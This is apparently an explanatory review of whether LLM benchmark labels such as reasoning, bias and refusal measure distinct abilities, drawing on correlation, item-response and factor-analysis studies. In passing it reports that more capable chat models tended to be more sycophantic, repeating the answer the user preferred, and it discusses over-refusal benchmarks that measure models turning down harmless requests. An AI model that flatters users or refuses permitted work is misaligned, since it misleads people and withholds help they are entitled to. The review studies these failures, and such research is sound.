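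The 53 models come from 31 families. Of the models, 43 are open and range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. The ten closed ones include OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model answered up to 1,000 items per benchmark, without worked examples in the prompt.

The analysis excludes eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best model scored barely higher than the median one, so the rankings contained little information. On the other four, three models that HELM had also tested ranked in a different order than in HELM, and the models' answers showed that format caused the difference. On one of these, bAbI, models were instructed to reply in a single word, but the stored solution for 52 of the 1,000 items was a two-step route, such as "west north". A model that followed the instruction and replied "west" got no point, and 47 models scored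 zero on all 52. Removing these eight benchmarks was reasonable, but it also removed some of the clearest method effects in the collection, so the results for the remaining 48 may understate how often format affects a ranking.

### Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models alike

Desai and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation for every pair of benchmarks. This correlation depends only on how the two benchmarks rank the models. Benchmarks with the same capability label agreed, and their average correlation was .29 higher than that of benchmarks with the same safety label, so capability labels pass the test of convergence.

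Except for summarisation, the capability labels failed the test of discrimination, because the average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was equal, to two decimal places, to the average between benchmarks with different labels. On average, a model's rank on one reasoning benchmark predicted its rank on knowledge or comprehension benchmarks as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning benchmark.

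Because two models can reach the same score through different items, Desai and colleagues also analysed single answers, on the 37 benchmarks whose items are either right or wrong. They used the simplest model from item response theory, which Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) also describe in *Item Response Scaling Laws*. Every language model has an ability θ, every item has a difficulty b, and the probability of a right answer is

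P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 per cent, and if ability is one unit higher, it is 73 per cent.

For two benchmarks A and B, they pooled the answers, hid a fifth of them and fitted this formula to the rest in two ways. One version gave each language model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They then checked which version predicted the hidden answers better. Suppose model X has an ability of 2 on A and 0 on B, and model Y has 0 on A and 2 on B. On an item from A with difficulty 0, the separate version predicts an 88 per cent chance of a correct answer for X and 50 per cent for Y. The shared version has to give both models an ability of about 1, so it predicts 73 per cent for each. If each model had the same ability on A as on B, the two versions would predict equally well.

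They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. Separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, 0.002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks and 0.011 for mixed pairs. Two reasoning benchmarks therefore differed from each other slightly more than a reasoning benchmark did from a knowledge benchmark. If the labels marked distinct abilities, the mixed pairs should have gained most.

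Truong and colleagues find that an ability estimated on one benchmark allows accurate forecasts of performance on others with the same measurement objective. This is again evidence of convergence. It is less favourable to labels than it sounds, because going by Desai and colleagues' figures, an estimate from a benchmark with a different capability label might allow nearly as accurate forecasts.

The way the models had to answer may have made reasoning look more like knowledge than it is. On multiple-choice benchmarks, the prompt asked for only the letter, and answers were limited to five tokens (words or pieces of words). A chat model that normally solves a law-school puzzle by writing out the possible arrangements couldn't write them out here. The prompt asked for a short step-by-step solution only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If models can't write out their work, a benchmark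 that would otherwise separate good reasoners from poor ones might mostly reflect general competence.

However, the result was similar for older and newer models. Desai and colleagues repeated their analyses on the 27 models released before October 2024 and on the 26 released later. The difference between within-label and between-label correlations was −.01 for the older models and .00 for the newer ones.

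### Safety labels fail in a different way

Many pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label hardly agreed about which models were better, and correlations within refusal, safety detection and bias were often near zero or negative. The analysis of single answers supports this. Modeling two benchmarks with separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.032 on average when they had the same safety label, compared with 0.012 when they had the same capability label. A good result on one bias benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on the others.

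Some safety benchmarks agree better with tests of capability than with one another. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found this earlier, for a different set of tests, in *Safetywashing*. They ran chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and reduced the results to a single capabilities score, the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then adjusted the safety benchmarks so that a higher score always meant safer, and correlated each one with the capabilities score.

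Ren and colleagues compared these correlations with two others to judge their size. Scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate about .82, and the capability benchmarks in their study correlated about .68 with one another. ETHICS, a test of everyday moral knowledge, correlated .82 with the capabilities score. TruthfulQA, which uses questions that invite common misconceptions, correlated .81, and two benchmarks for studying how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves correlated .78 and .89. A developer who simply trains a larger model will usually improve on such tests and can then present the gain as progress in safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

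Some benchmarks did not follow this pattern. Resistance to sycophancy correlated −.67 with the capabilities score, so more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic, meaning that they repeated the answer the user preferred. Three bias tests had weak correlations, between −.37 and .33. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. A weak correlation with capability also doesn't show that a test is good, because random scores would correlate weakly too.

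Desai and colleagues confirm part of this with their larger set. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, in absolute value, with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks under other safety labels. The average difference was only .04, though, and neither group explains these benchmarks well.

Refusal and over-refusal are the most clearly separate labels. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks test whether it helps with harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The average correlation between the two groups was −.42, and using separate abilities for them raised the AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pair of labels. These results support the designers' reason for creating over-refusal benchmarks, which was that refusal scores alone can't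 show whether a model is too cautious.

But a negative correlation can also arise from a single disposition, such as caution, that the two tests score in opposite directions. A model that refused every request would get full marks for refusal and none for over-refusal, and a model that helped with everything would get the reverse. The formula with one shared ability can't represent this, because in it a higher ability always means more right answers on both tests. The correlation of −.42 is too weak for caution to explain all the differences between models, unless the scores are very noisy. The result shows that neither score can replace the other, but it is weaker evidence that models have two separate abilities.

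### What a shared format explains

The best evidence of method effects in Desai and colleagues' data comes from the bias benchmarks, because several give separate scores for race and gender. This is close to the grid Campbell and Fiske wanted, with race and gender bias as the traits and the benchmarks as the methods. If the benchmarks measured gender bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should agree more closely than a gender score and a race score from the same one. Instead, scores from the same benchmark for different groups correlated .72 higher, on average, than scores from different benchmarks for the same group. Perhaps a model's treatment of race and gender reflects one general tendency, which would explain the agreement within a benchmark but not why the benchmarks disagree so much about gender.

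The wider test of format is harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a stored solution, and free answers that a language model judges. For every pair of benchmarks, they recorded whether the two shared a label and whether they shared a format. They then used a regression to predict the pair's correlation from these two factors, estimating the contribution of each with the other held constant. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label, so a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared label. When they reduced the formats to two, judged by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for label fell to −0.058, so a shared label no longer predicted greater agreement.

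These numbers are not enough to conclude that format matters and labels don't. Every benchmark in this test that uses a language model as judge is a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, has no judge. When the judged benchmarks agree with one another, the cause may therefore be the scoring, the subject or both. The regression favours format partly because reasoning and comprehension benchmarks also agree with each other, and the simpler coding counts them as the same format although their labels differ.

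The informative case is the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, which supports the format explanation because it ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like other refusal benchmarks. But choosing the safer of two options may also be a different task from refusing a harmful request, since a model can choose the safe answer and still comply when somebody makes the request. To settle this, researchers would need judged tests of reasoning and more refusal tests without a judge. Desai and colleagues did rule out the choice of judge as a simpler explanation. The result did not change when they replaced their default judge, a Qwen model, with a Llama model on the four benchmarks for which they had verdicts from both.

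Ren and colleagues give a clearer example of how a scoring rule can change what a label means. Using the same questions from the MMLU knowledge test, they scored calibration in two ways, where calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy correlated .20 with accuracy. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the outcomes, correlated .96 with accuracy.

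The Brier score reflects a model's knowledge as well as its calibration. Suppose one model is right half the time and always assigns its answers a probability of 50 per cent, while another is right nine times in ten and always assigns 90 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but in the simplest form of the Brier score, where 0 is best, the first model scores 0.25 and the second 0.09. A table that ranks models by Brier score under the heading "calibration" will therefore mostly rank them by how much they know.

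### A bias benchmark that behaves like a reasoning test

Desai and colleagues also looked for individual benchmarks with the wrong label. Their main example is BBQ, a question-answering benchmark for social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The options are Maria, John and "not answerable". The last is correct, because going to the gym together gives no reason to call either the strong one.

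A model with a stereotype about men may answer "John". But a model that always picks a person because it doesn't detect that information is missing will also answer "John" about half the time, and it will be wrong every time without having any stereotype. A model with many stereotypes can still get the item right if it detects the missing information. Accuracy counts all wrong answers alike. BBQ has a separate bias score, which depends on whether a model's answers lean towards the stereotype, but developers report accuracy more often.

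An earlier factor analysis of HELM results had grouped BBQ with reasoning, so Desai and colleagues tested whether "reasoning" fits BBQ better than "bias". They took the average correlation between BBQ accuracy and the reasoning benchmarks, ignoring minus signs, and subtracted BBQ's average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. A positive difference favours the reasoning label. The difference was .15, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from .07 to .23, and it was positive among both the older and the newer models.

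This is good evidence that BBQ accuracy doesn't belong with the other bias benchmarks, but weaker evidence that BBQ is a reasoning test. Bias benchmarks hardly correlate with one another, so almost any test that depends on competence might correlate better with a group of capability benchmarks. Reasoning benchmarks also rank models much as knowledge benchmarks do, so BBQ would probably have fit in either group. The label "general competence at answering questions" would fit the data about as well as "reasoning".

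BBQ also has items in which the text supplies the answer, and Desai and colleagues' accuracy score averages these with the ambiguous ones. In Ren and colleagues' earlier study, scores on the items with an answer correlated .77 with general capability, while scores on the ambiguous items correlated −.37. If the second figure also reflects accuracy and not the bias score, BBQ's resemblance to reasoning comes from the items with an answer in the text, and the gym question is a poor illustration of it. Desai and colleagues could check this by running their test on the two kinds of item separately.

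The label matters in practice because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to one survey. Readers might take a higher score to mean that a model is less prejudiced, when better reading comprehension could have caused the increase.

A second case, DecodingTrust-Fair, shows a limit of the method. In this benchmark, models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from a list of attributes, including race and gender, and a model scores worse the more its predictions differ between groups. The benchmark was closer to knowledge than to bias, by .14, but its correlation with knowledge was negative. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model with more knowledge of historical inequality may reproduce it in its predictions. If so, the benchmark penalises a use of knowledge, and relabelling it "knowledge" would be misleading.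 OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, was closer to its own label than to any capability label they tried, with results between −.62 and −.52, so the procedure doesn't move every safety benchmark into a capability group.

### Can the labels be defended?

A defender of the labels could say that some abilities are composites whose parts need not correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and skin colour, and is useful even if a baby's heart rate is a poor guide to its colour. Safety may be similar, since a model can protect private data and still give biased advice. This is a fair defence of using a broad label such as "bias" to name a checklist. But someone has to choose the checklist's items and their weights, and one item can't represent the whole list. Developers treat BBQ as if it could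 when they report it alone. The defence also doesn't apply to reasoning and knowledge, whose benchmarks agree too closely across labels.

Two benchmarks may also disagree because they are based on different but defensible views of the target. In the bias group, for example, one benchmark measures whether a model's decisions change with a person's race or gender when they shouldn't, while another rewards a model for treating groups differently where the law or the context calls for it. A model that ignores group membership would do well on the first and badly on the second, and both could be valid. The low correlation would then be evidence against the shared label, not against either benchmark. The grouping claim still fails in this case, and anyone who sees only the word "bias" in a table will be misled.

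The best defense of capability labels may be that Desai and colleagues didn't first remove general ability, the tendency of some models to be better at nearly everything. They acknowledge this and suggest subtracting general ability in future work. To see why this could matter, suppose every benchmark correlates .80 with general ability. Two benchmarks with nothing else in common would correlate .64 (.80 × .80). If two reasoning benchmarks correlate .70 and a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark correlate .66, the labels seem to make no difference. Once general ability is removed, the correlations are .17 and .06, and a modest distinction appears.

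In the actual data, though, the average difference between the two kinds of pair was zero, not .04. If benchmarks depend on general ability to about the same degree, removing it leaves equal correlations equal. The reply can therefore support the labels only if benchmarks differ greatly in that dependence, or if the averages hide a distinction between particular labels. Noise could also hide such a distinction. The sample from MATH, a set of competition problems, contained only 30 items, which makes its scores noisy, and noisy scores correlate less with everything, including other tests of the same ability.

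The choice of models may matter more. Campbell and Fiske point out that correlations depend on who takes the tests. In a group of toddlers and adults, vocabulary and jumping distance would correlate strongly because the adults would be better at both, but the correlation would be much weaker among adults alone. A set of models ranging from half a billion to hundreds of billions of parameters is similarly mixed. Splitting the set by release date doesn't help, since both halves contain very small and very large models. Reasoning and knowledge might well be distinguishable among models of similar size, and someone choosing between two leading models needs to know about such differences.

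## How many separate abilities do model scores reveal?

Desai and colleagues suggest subtracting general ability before comparing labels, which requires estimating it. Psychologists do this with factor analysis, which infers a few unobserved variables, called latent factors, from the correlations among many scores. A factor that affects nearly all the scores is called a general factor. The method also gives a rough count of the ways models differ. If three factors account for most of the differences between models on 50 benchmarks, the scores alone give little reason to speak of 50 abilities, or even ten.

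### The factor model

For one language model and one test, the factor model is

xᵢ = λᵢ₁f₁ + λᵢ₂f₂ + … + λᵢₖfₖ + eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's score on test i, rescaled so that the average over all models is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The numbers f₁ to fₖ are the model's levels on k factors. The loading λᵢ₁ is how much the score on test i rises when the first factor rises by one unit, and it is the same for every model. The error eᵢ covers whatever affects test i alone, such as an odd answer format or luck. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the equation for all tests at once as x = Lf + e, where L is a table with one row of loadings per test.

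Researchers observe only the scores and have to infer the factors and loadings from them. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Suppose three tests correlate .72, .63 and .56. Loadings of .9, .8 and .7 reproduce these numbers, since .9 × .8 = .72, .9 × .7 = .63 and .8 × .7 = .56. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81 per cent for the first test and 49 per cent for the third.

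With two or more factors, different sets of loadings can fit the same data equally well. Suppose models take two tests of comprehension and two of mathematics:

| Test | Solution A, factor 1 | Solution A, factor 2 | Solution B, factor 1 | Solution B, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | .80 | 0 | .57 | .57 |
| Dialogues | .80 | 0 | .57 | .57 |
| Algebra | 0 | .80 | .57 | −.57 |
| Geometry | 0 | .80 | .57 | −.57 |

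To get the correlation between two tests, we multiply their loadings on each factor and add the results. Apart from rounding, both solutions give .64 for two tests of the same kind and 0 for two tests of different kinds. Solution A describes two separate skills, comprehension and mathematics. Solution B describes a general ability and a second factor on which models score high if they are better at comprehension than at mathematics. We could not choose between them with any amount of data of this kind. Analysts usually pick the solution that is easiest to interpret, in which each test loads strongly on only a few factors. They call this step rotation.

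Kearns also distinguishes exploratory from confirmatory analysis. In an exploratory analysis, the software estimates every loading freely, and the researcher interprets the factors afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher first sets some loadings to zero on theoretical grounds. For example, she might require theory-of-mind tests to load only on a theory-of-mind factor, and then check how well this restricted model reproduces the correlations. A confirmatory analysis can therefore show that a set of labels fits the data poorly.

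The restrictions can be no better than the definitions they are based on. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of one researcher who defines mathematical ability as skill in addition and subtraction, and another who defines it as skill in multiplication and division. Their findings could contradict each other even though both use the same name for the ability.

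### From three factors to one, and to eight

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran an exploratory analysis of 29 models' scores on 27 tasks from the HELM suite. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modeling.

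But the three-factor model fitted the data badly. Kearns reports a comparative fit index of .70, where 1 is best and researchers conventionally want at least .90. A poor fit isn't surprising with only 29 language models. These ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters, and the comprehension factor correlated .70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. All of them predate February 2023, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

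Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested borrowed human categories more directly. By Kearns's account, they began with 3,862 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They then ran a confirmatory analysis with factors from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, including fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. No acceptable statistical model separated the tests along these lines. The statistical model that fit had one factor combining reading, writing and specialised knowledge, and another that loaded on every test. This second factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, and Ilić and Gignac called it artificial general ability.

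This result matters for the frameworks that take their categories from the same theory, because the separate broad abilities that psychologists find in people's scores did not appear in these models' scores. But the leaderboard's tests were not designed to measure those abilities, and Ilić and Gignac had to assign tests to factors from descriptions of the tasks. Wrong assignments may therefore explain why the abilities did not appear.

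In a more recent analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found only one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The scores came from the website Artificial Analysis. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above .76 on it.

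The single factor may partly reflect which benchmarks a leaderboard lists. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models adapted versions of three neuropsychological tests. The models' average scores on these tests correlated .86 with their average scores on ten standard benchmarks, which fits a general factor. But scores on the test in which models complete a matrix of pictures correlated only .09 with the standard benchmarks, and .87 with ARC-AGI 2, another set of visual puzzles. That looks like a separate visual ability that the ten benchmarks don't measure, but only six models had scores on both visual tests, so the true correlation between them could be anywhere from about .2 to .99.

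In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reached a very different count. They tested 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they call skills. These include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. When they removed 30 per cent of the models at random and repeated the analysis, they found nearly the same factors.

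The two analyses could both be sound even though one found one factor and the other found eight. Ten similar benchmarks reveal fewer distinctions than 44 varied tasks can. Maimon and colleagues also used a more lenient rule for keeping factors, which required each to account for more variance than a single test, and aimed to explain 85 per cent of the variance in total. They required the factors to be uncorrelated and rotated them so that each task would load on few of them, which can spread a general factor over several narrower ones, as in Solution A above. Their open models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, a narrower range than in most of the other studies, so size could account for less of the variation in scores.

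Maimon and colleagues offer human preferences as outside evidence for their eight skills. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the ratings of 13 models correlated .73 with the average of each model's skill scores. But the same ratings correlated about .86 with the plain average of each model's task scores. The comparison gives no reason to prefer the eight skills to a single average for predicting which models people like. It isn't evidence against the skills either, because averaging the skill scores removes the differences between them.

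### Do tests from cognitive psychology form the expected groups?

The analyses so far reveal little about theory of mind or metacognition, because few standard benchmarks test them. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test both in *CogBattery*. They adapted 13 tasks from psychology laboratories to text and gave them to 54 open models from 23 families, with 0.36 to 141 billion parameters. The tasks fall into five groups by origin: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition. The social reasoning tasks use false-belief stories and questions about what one person thinks another thinks. In the metacognition tasks, models rate their confidence in their answers or bet on them.

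Scores on the 13 tasks shared two dimensions. The larger one accounted for 39 per cent of the variance and correlated .80 with the logarithm of the parameter count. This share is much smaller than the 75 per cent in the leaderboard data, so how dominant a general factor appears depends heavily on the tests. The smaller dimension changed a good deal when Hou and colleagues resampled the model families, and they don't name it.

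They then tested whether the five groups helped to predict scores. They set aside one family of models and used the others to learn how well a model's general level, computed from 12 tasks, predicts its score on the remaining task. Next they added the model's results on other tasks from the same group as the remaining task. If the groups reflected separate abilities, a model that was unusually good at false-belief stories for its general level should also have been unusually good at the other social task. The added results reduced the prediction error by only 3 per cent, with a confidence interval from −6 to 6 per cent. Of all 600,600 ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes, 14.6 per cent did at least as well.

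A test that found no advantage for the groups might have been too weak to detect one. To check this, Hou and colleagues simulated 100 sets of scores in which the groups were about as strong as in human data. In 97 of them, at most 5 per cent of random groupings did as well as the true one. The comparison with random groupings would probably have detected groups as strong as those in people, though it could have missed weaker ones. The interval around the reduction in error was much less sensitive, excluding zero in only 26 of the 100 simulations.

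Comparing models with people directly was harder because it requires people who have each taken several of the tasks. One dataset had scores from 345 people on two working-memory tasks and three control tasks. In people, tasks from the same group correlated .16 higher on average than tasks from different groups, while in models the difference was −.02. This fits the idea that human categories don't carry over to models, but the interval for the gap between people and models ran from −.10 to .37, so there may be no gap. In a second dataset, the result depended on how the researchers scored a memory test.

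The text versions may also have changed what the tasks require. In the digit-span task, for example, the models could still see the digits. In the betting task, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet, so their bets can't show whether they know when they are right. These problems could hide real groups. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using the labels for these 13 adapted tasks than against the idea that models have separate social or metacognitive abilities.

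### How model size can create a general factor

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. Suppose skill A = S + a and skill B = S + b, where S depends on the model's size and a and b do not. Suppose also that S has a variance of 4 across models, a and b each have a variance of 1, and all three are independent.

Each skill then has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. A and B share only S, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is 4/5 = .8. Among models of equal size, S is constant and only a and b vary. Since a and b are independent, the correlation is 0.

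If ten skills are built in the same way, every pair correlates .8, and a factor analysis would find a single factor that loads about .89 on each skill and accounts for 80 per cent of the variance, slightly more than Haznitrama and colleagues found. The models in this example have only ten separate skills that all improve with size, but someone who didn't know the models' sizes might call the factor general intelligence.

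In real data, model size explains only part of the pattern. Kearns analysed 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logical deduction, counting objects and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was .64, and it was still .48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's parameter count predicted. When Hou and colleagues adjusted their 13 tasks for size, the share of the main dimension fell from 39 to 27 per cent.

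Parameter count is only a rough measure of scale, though. A developer can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text, and the one with more training will usually be better at many things. Truong and colleagues found that a model's estimated ability rises linearly with the logarithm of its training compute, the total calculation used to train it. Part of the remaining .48 may therefore reflect differences in training between models of equal size. It may also reflect other things that improve many skills at once, such as cleaner data.

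Adjusting for size can also remove too much. Larger models may do better because they have more of a single general ability. If so, subtracting the effect of size also subtracts that ability, and the correlations fall just as they would if size had improved ten separate skills. We can see from the leaderboard that size matters, but not whether it improves one general ability or many separate skills.

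### Kearns's attempt to separate scale from ability

Instead of subtracting the effect of size from the scores, Kearns builds it into the factor model. In what Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, a language model's level on factor j is

fⱼ = wⱼ · log(n) + rⱼ

where n is the number of parameters, wⱼ is the rate at which the ability grows with size, and rⱼ is the part that size doesn't predict. The abilities then produce the test scores through loadings and errors as before. The advantage over a plain subtraction is that each ability can grow with size at its own rate, and that quirks of single tests go into the error instead of into the ability.

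Kearns also transforms the scores, because percentages compress differences near the top and near the level of guessing. On a test with two options per question, where guessing gives .50, the transformation turns a score s into log((s − .50)/(1 − s)), apart from constants. A rise from .75 to .79 then becomes about 0.3 units, and a rise from .95 to .99 about 1.7. Giving more weight to gains near the top makes sense if the last few items are the hardest, but it also magnifies the effect of errors in the answer key, which matter most there.

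Without these changes, one dominant factor accounted for 72 per cent of the tasks' shared variance. With both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a proxy for size.

The thesis's own comparisons don't support that conclusion very well. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 per cent, almost the same as with size. So the transformation split the dominant factor, and the size term contributed little to the split. Including size improved the two statistics that reward a good fit and penalise extra complexity, but it slightly worsened the overall fit. Kearns also lets the factors correlate, so a general ability could still be present as a correlation among the three. Every task was also multiple choice, so some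 of what the tasks share may come from the test format.

Kearns then tested how well the model predicts scores on a new task. Kearns withheld one task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the lower 80 per cent of scores on the withheld task to learn how those abilities relate to it, then predicted the top 20 per cent. The main method for comparison was principal component analysis, a related method that has no error term and so treats all differences in scores as something to explain. Kearns describes earlier work in which Ruan and colleagues applied it to seven benchmarks and 77 models, and the largest component accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance.

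The average squared prediction error over the 19 tasks was 1.16 for Kearns's model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for parameter count alone. Kearns's model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error wasn't statistically significant (p = .64). About 70 per cent of that difference came from one task, which involves working out when a person could have gone somewhere given the rest of their day. Without that task, the averages would be about 0.89 for Kearns's model and 0.99 for principal components.

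Both methods that used scores from other tasks predicted performance much better than parameter count did, so the scores contain information about models that parameter count doesn't. That information could still be a single general level of ability, since a good measure of general ability would beat parameter count, as would a good set of separate abilities.

Kearns's factors don't correspond to familiar labels, either. One loads strongly on counting objects, understanding dates and recommending films. Another covers detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and loads moderately on logical deduction. A third covers tasks that require the model to track a changing situation over several steps. If this structure is right, "reasoning" is spread over at least two factors.

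### Does one factor mean one ability?

Even if researchers resolved all these problems and found a single general factor among models of equal size and training, it would still describe differences between models. House size is a good general factor for a list of properties because larger houses tend to have larger kitchens and more bathrooms, but kitchens and bathrooms are still separate rooms. Similarly, better data may improve a model's arithmetic and story comprehension through entirely separate mechanisms. To find out whether one mechanism serves both, researchers would have to change something inside a single model and see which scores move.

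Factor analysis can also miss an ability that every model has. If every model in a sample answered Anna's story correctly, scores on it would have no variance and could not contribute to any factor. An analyst would then find no theory-of-mind factor, even if every model had the ability. Each factor is a way in which models differ, so there can be fewer factors than abilities.

Most statistical methods designed for human test-takers also assume that the test-takers are independent, and language models often aren't. Many models on a public leaderboard are adapted versions of the same few base models. If a sample contains 100 versions of a base model that is good at mathematics and stories, and 100 versions of one that is bad at both, scores on the two will correlate almost perfectly across the 200 models, although the data contain only two independent cases. The large samples in some of these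 studies are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results, whereas Ilić and Gignac removed most of their sample as redundant. Hou and colleagues resampled whole families of models, which is one reason their intervals are so wide.

Adjusting for shared ancestry can change which abilities researchers infer from model scores. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* treats the base model as a common cause of the scores of more than 1,500 leaderboard models on six benchmarks. It finds three factors in a chain, in which general problem-solving affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning. On this account, the factors are not independent, and a mathematics score also reflects how well a model follows instructions. But the direction of these effects is inferred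 from observed scores and statistical assumptions, not from an experiment that improved a model's instruction following and then measured its mathematics.

Developers also choose which models to release. If they drop models that do badly in internal tests, the released models are not a random sample of all models, and factors found in one year's models may not reappear in the next year's.

### What's in a factor's name?

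The calculation produces loadings, and somebody then has to decide what the tests with high loadings have in common. Maimon and colleagues gave part of this job to two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which worked from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. This procedure is quick and repeatable, and the names changed little with different judge models and prompts. But agreement among judges shows only that a name suits the task descriptions, since all of them could miss a format or an easy clue that the tasks share.

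Some of the names fit their factors loosely. "Entailment and bias" loads highly on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another (.92 and .89), but also on BBQ (.73) and the MMLU knowledge test (.64). "Social and ethical judgement" has its highest loadings on a test about toxic comments (.38) and on MMLU (.33), so it accounts for only 14 per cent (.38 squared) of the variance in the task that represents it best. A reader who saw a model's rank on "social and ethical judgement" would probably expect the factor to explain much more.

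BBQ, a bias benchmark by name, shows how much a capability label depends on who chooses it. The HELM study's first author classified it as inductive reasoning, and it loaded on the factor that Burnell, Hao and colleagues named reasoning. In the analysis by Maimon and colleagues, it loads most strongly on entailment and bias. BBQ was grouped with different benchmarks in each analysis, and people name a factor after the benchmarks they notice in it.

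Maimon and colleagues present their factor names as descriptions that don't affect the calculations, which is fair. The names become a problem when a reader takes them as predictions about tests that weren't in the analysis. One could check such a prediction by fixing the name first, then choosing some new tests that should depend on the named ability and some that shouldn't, and seeing whether the loadings agree. For example, a factor called social judgement should have a high loading for a new test of tact and a low one for a new test of history. This would be a confirmatory analysis, which Kearns also recommends as the next step for the factors in the thesis.

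### What a general factor leaves for the labels

Ilić and Gignac note that in people a general factor exists alongside narrower ones, so finding one in models doesn't by itself make separate labels wrong. We still need to know how much a label such as "reasoning" adds once we know a model's general level. In the data of Haznitrama and colleagues, every benchmark loads above .76 on the general factor, which therefore accounts for at least 58 per cent of the variance in each one. That leaves at most 42 per cent for the labelled ability, the format of the test and noise combined. A higher score on a benchmark labelled "reasoning" is thus mainly evidence that a model is better overall, at least in a sample that mixes weak and strong models.

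The narrower factors that researchers have found don't agree well with one another or with the usual labels. This weakens the grouping claim for the sets of tests in these studies, but less so for tests designed to isolate one ability. The picture puzzles in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues are a hint that such tests might behave differently.

A developer also can't tell from a general factor what training will do. Skills A and B from the example above correlate .8 across models because both grow with size. A developer who trains a model on A without making it larger raises only a, and B stays where it was. If the correlation came from a general ability that both tests use, and the training improved that ability, B would rise too. The scores of existing models look the same in both cases.

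## Can a label be checked against what each task requires?

Correlations across a leaderboard show how models differ, but they don't show what a task requires of any one model. To find out, researchers can rate the demands of each item. They can also disable part of a model and see which scores fall, or they can change an item in a way that shouldn't matter to a model with the named ability and see whether the answers change. Each method works on one model at a time, so differences in size or ancestry between models can't produce the result.

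### Rating the demands of each item

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales for the demands of text items. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or "mind modelling and social cognition", and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long it takes, since both can make it harder without requiring more of any ability. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with a description and three examples for every level. A nineteenth number measures how likely a guess is to fail.

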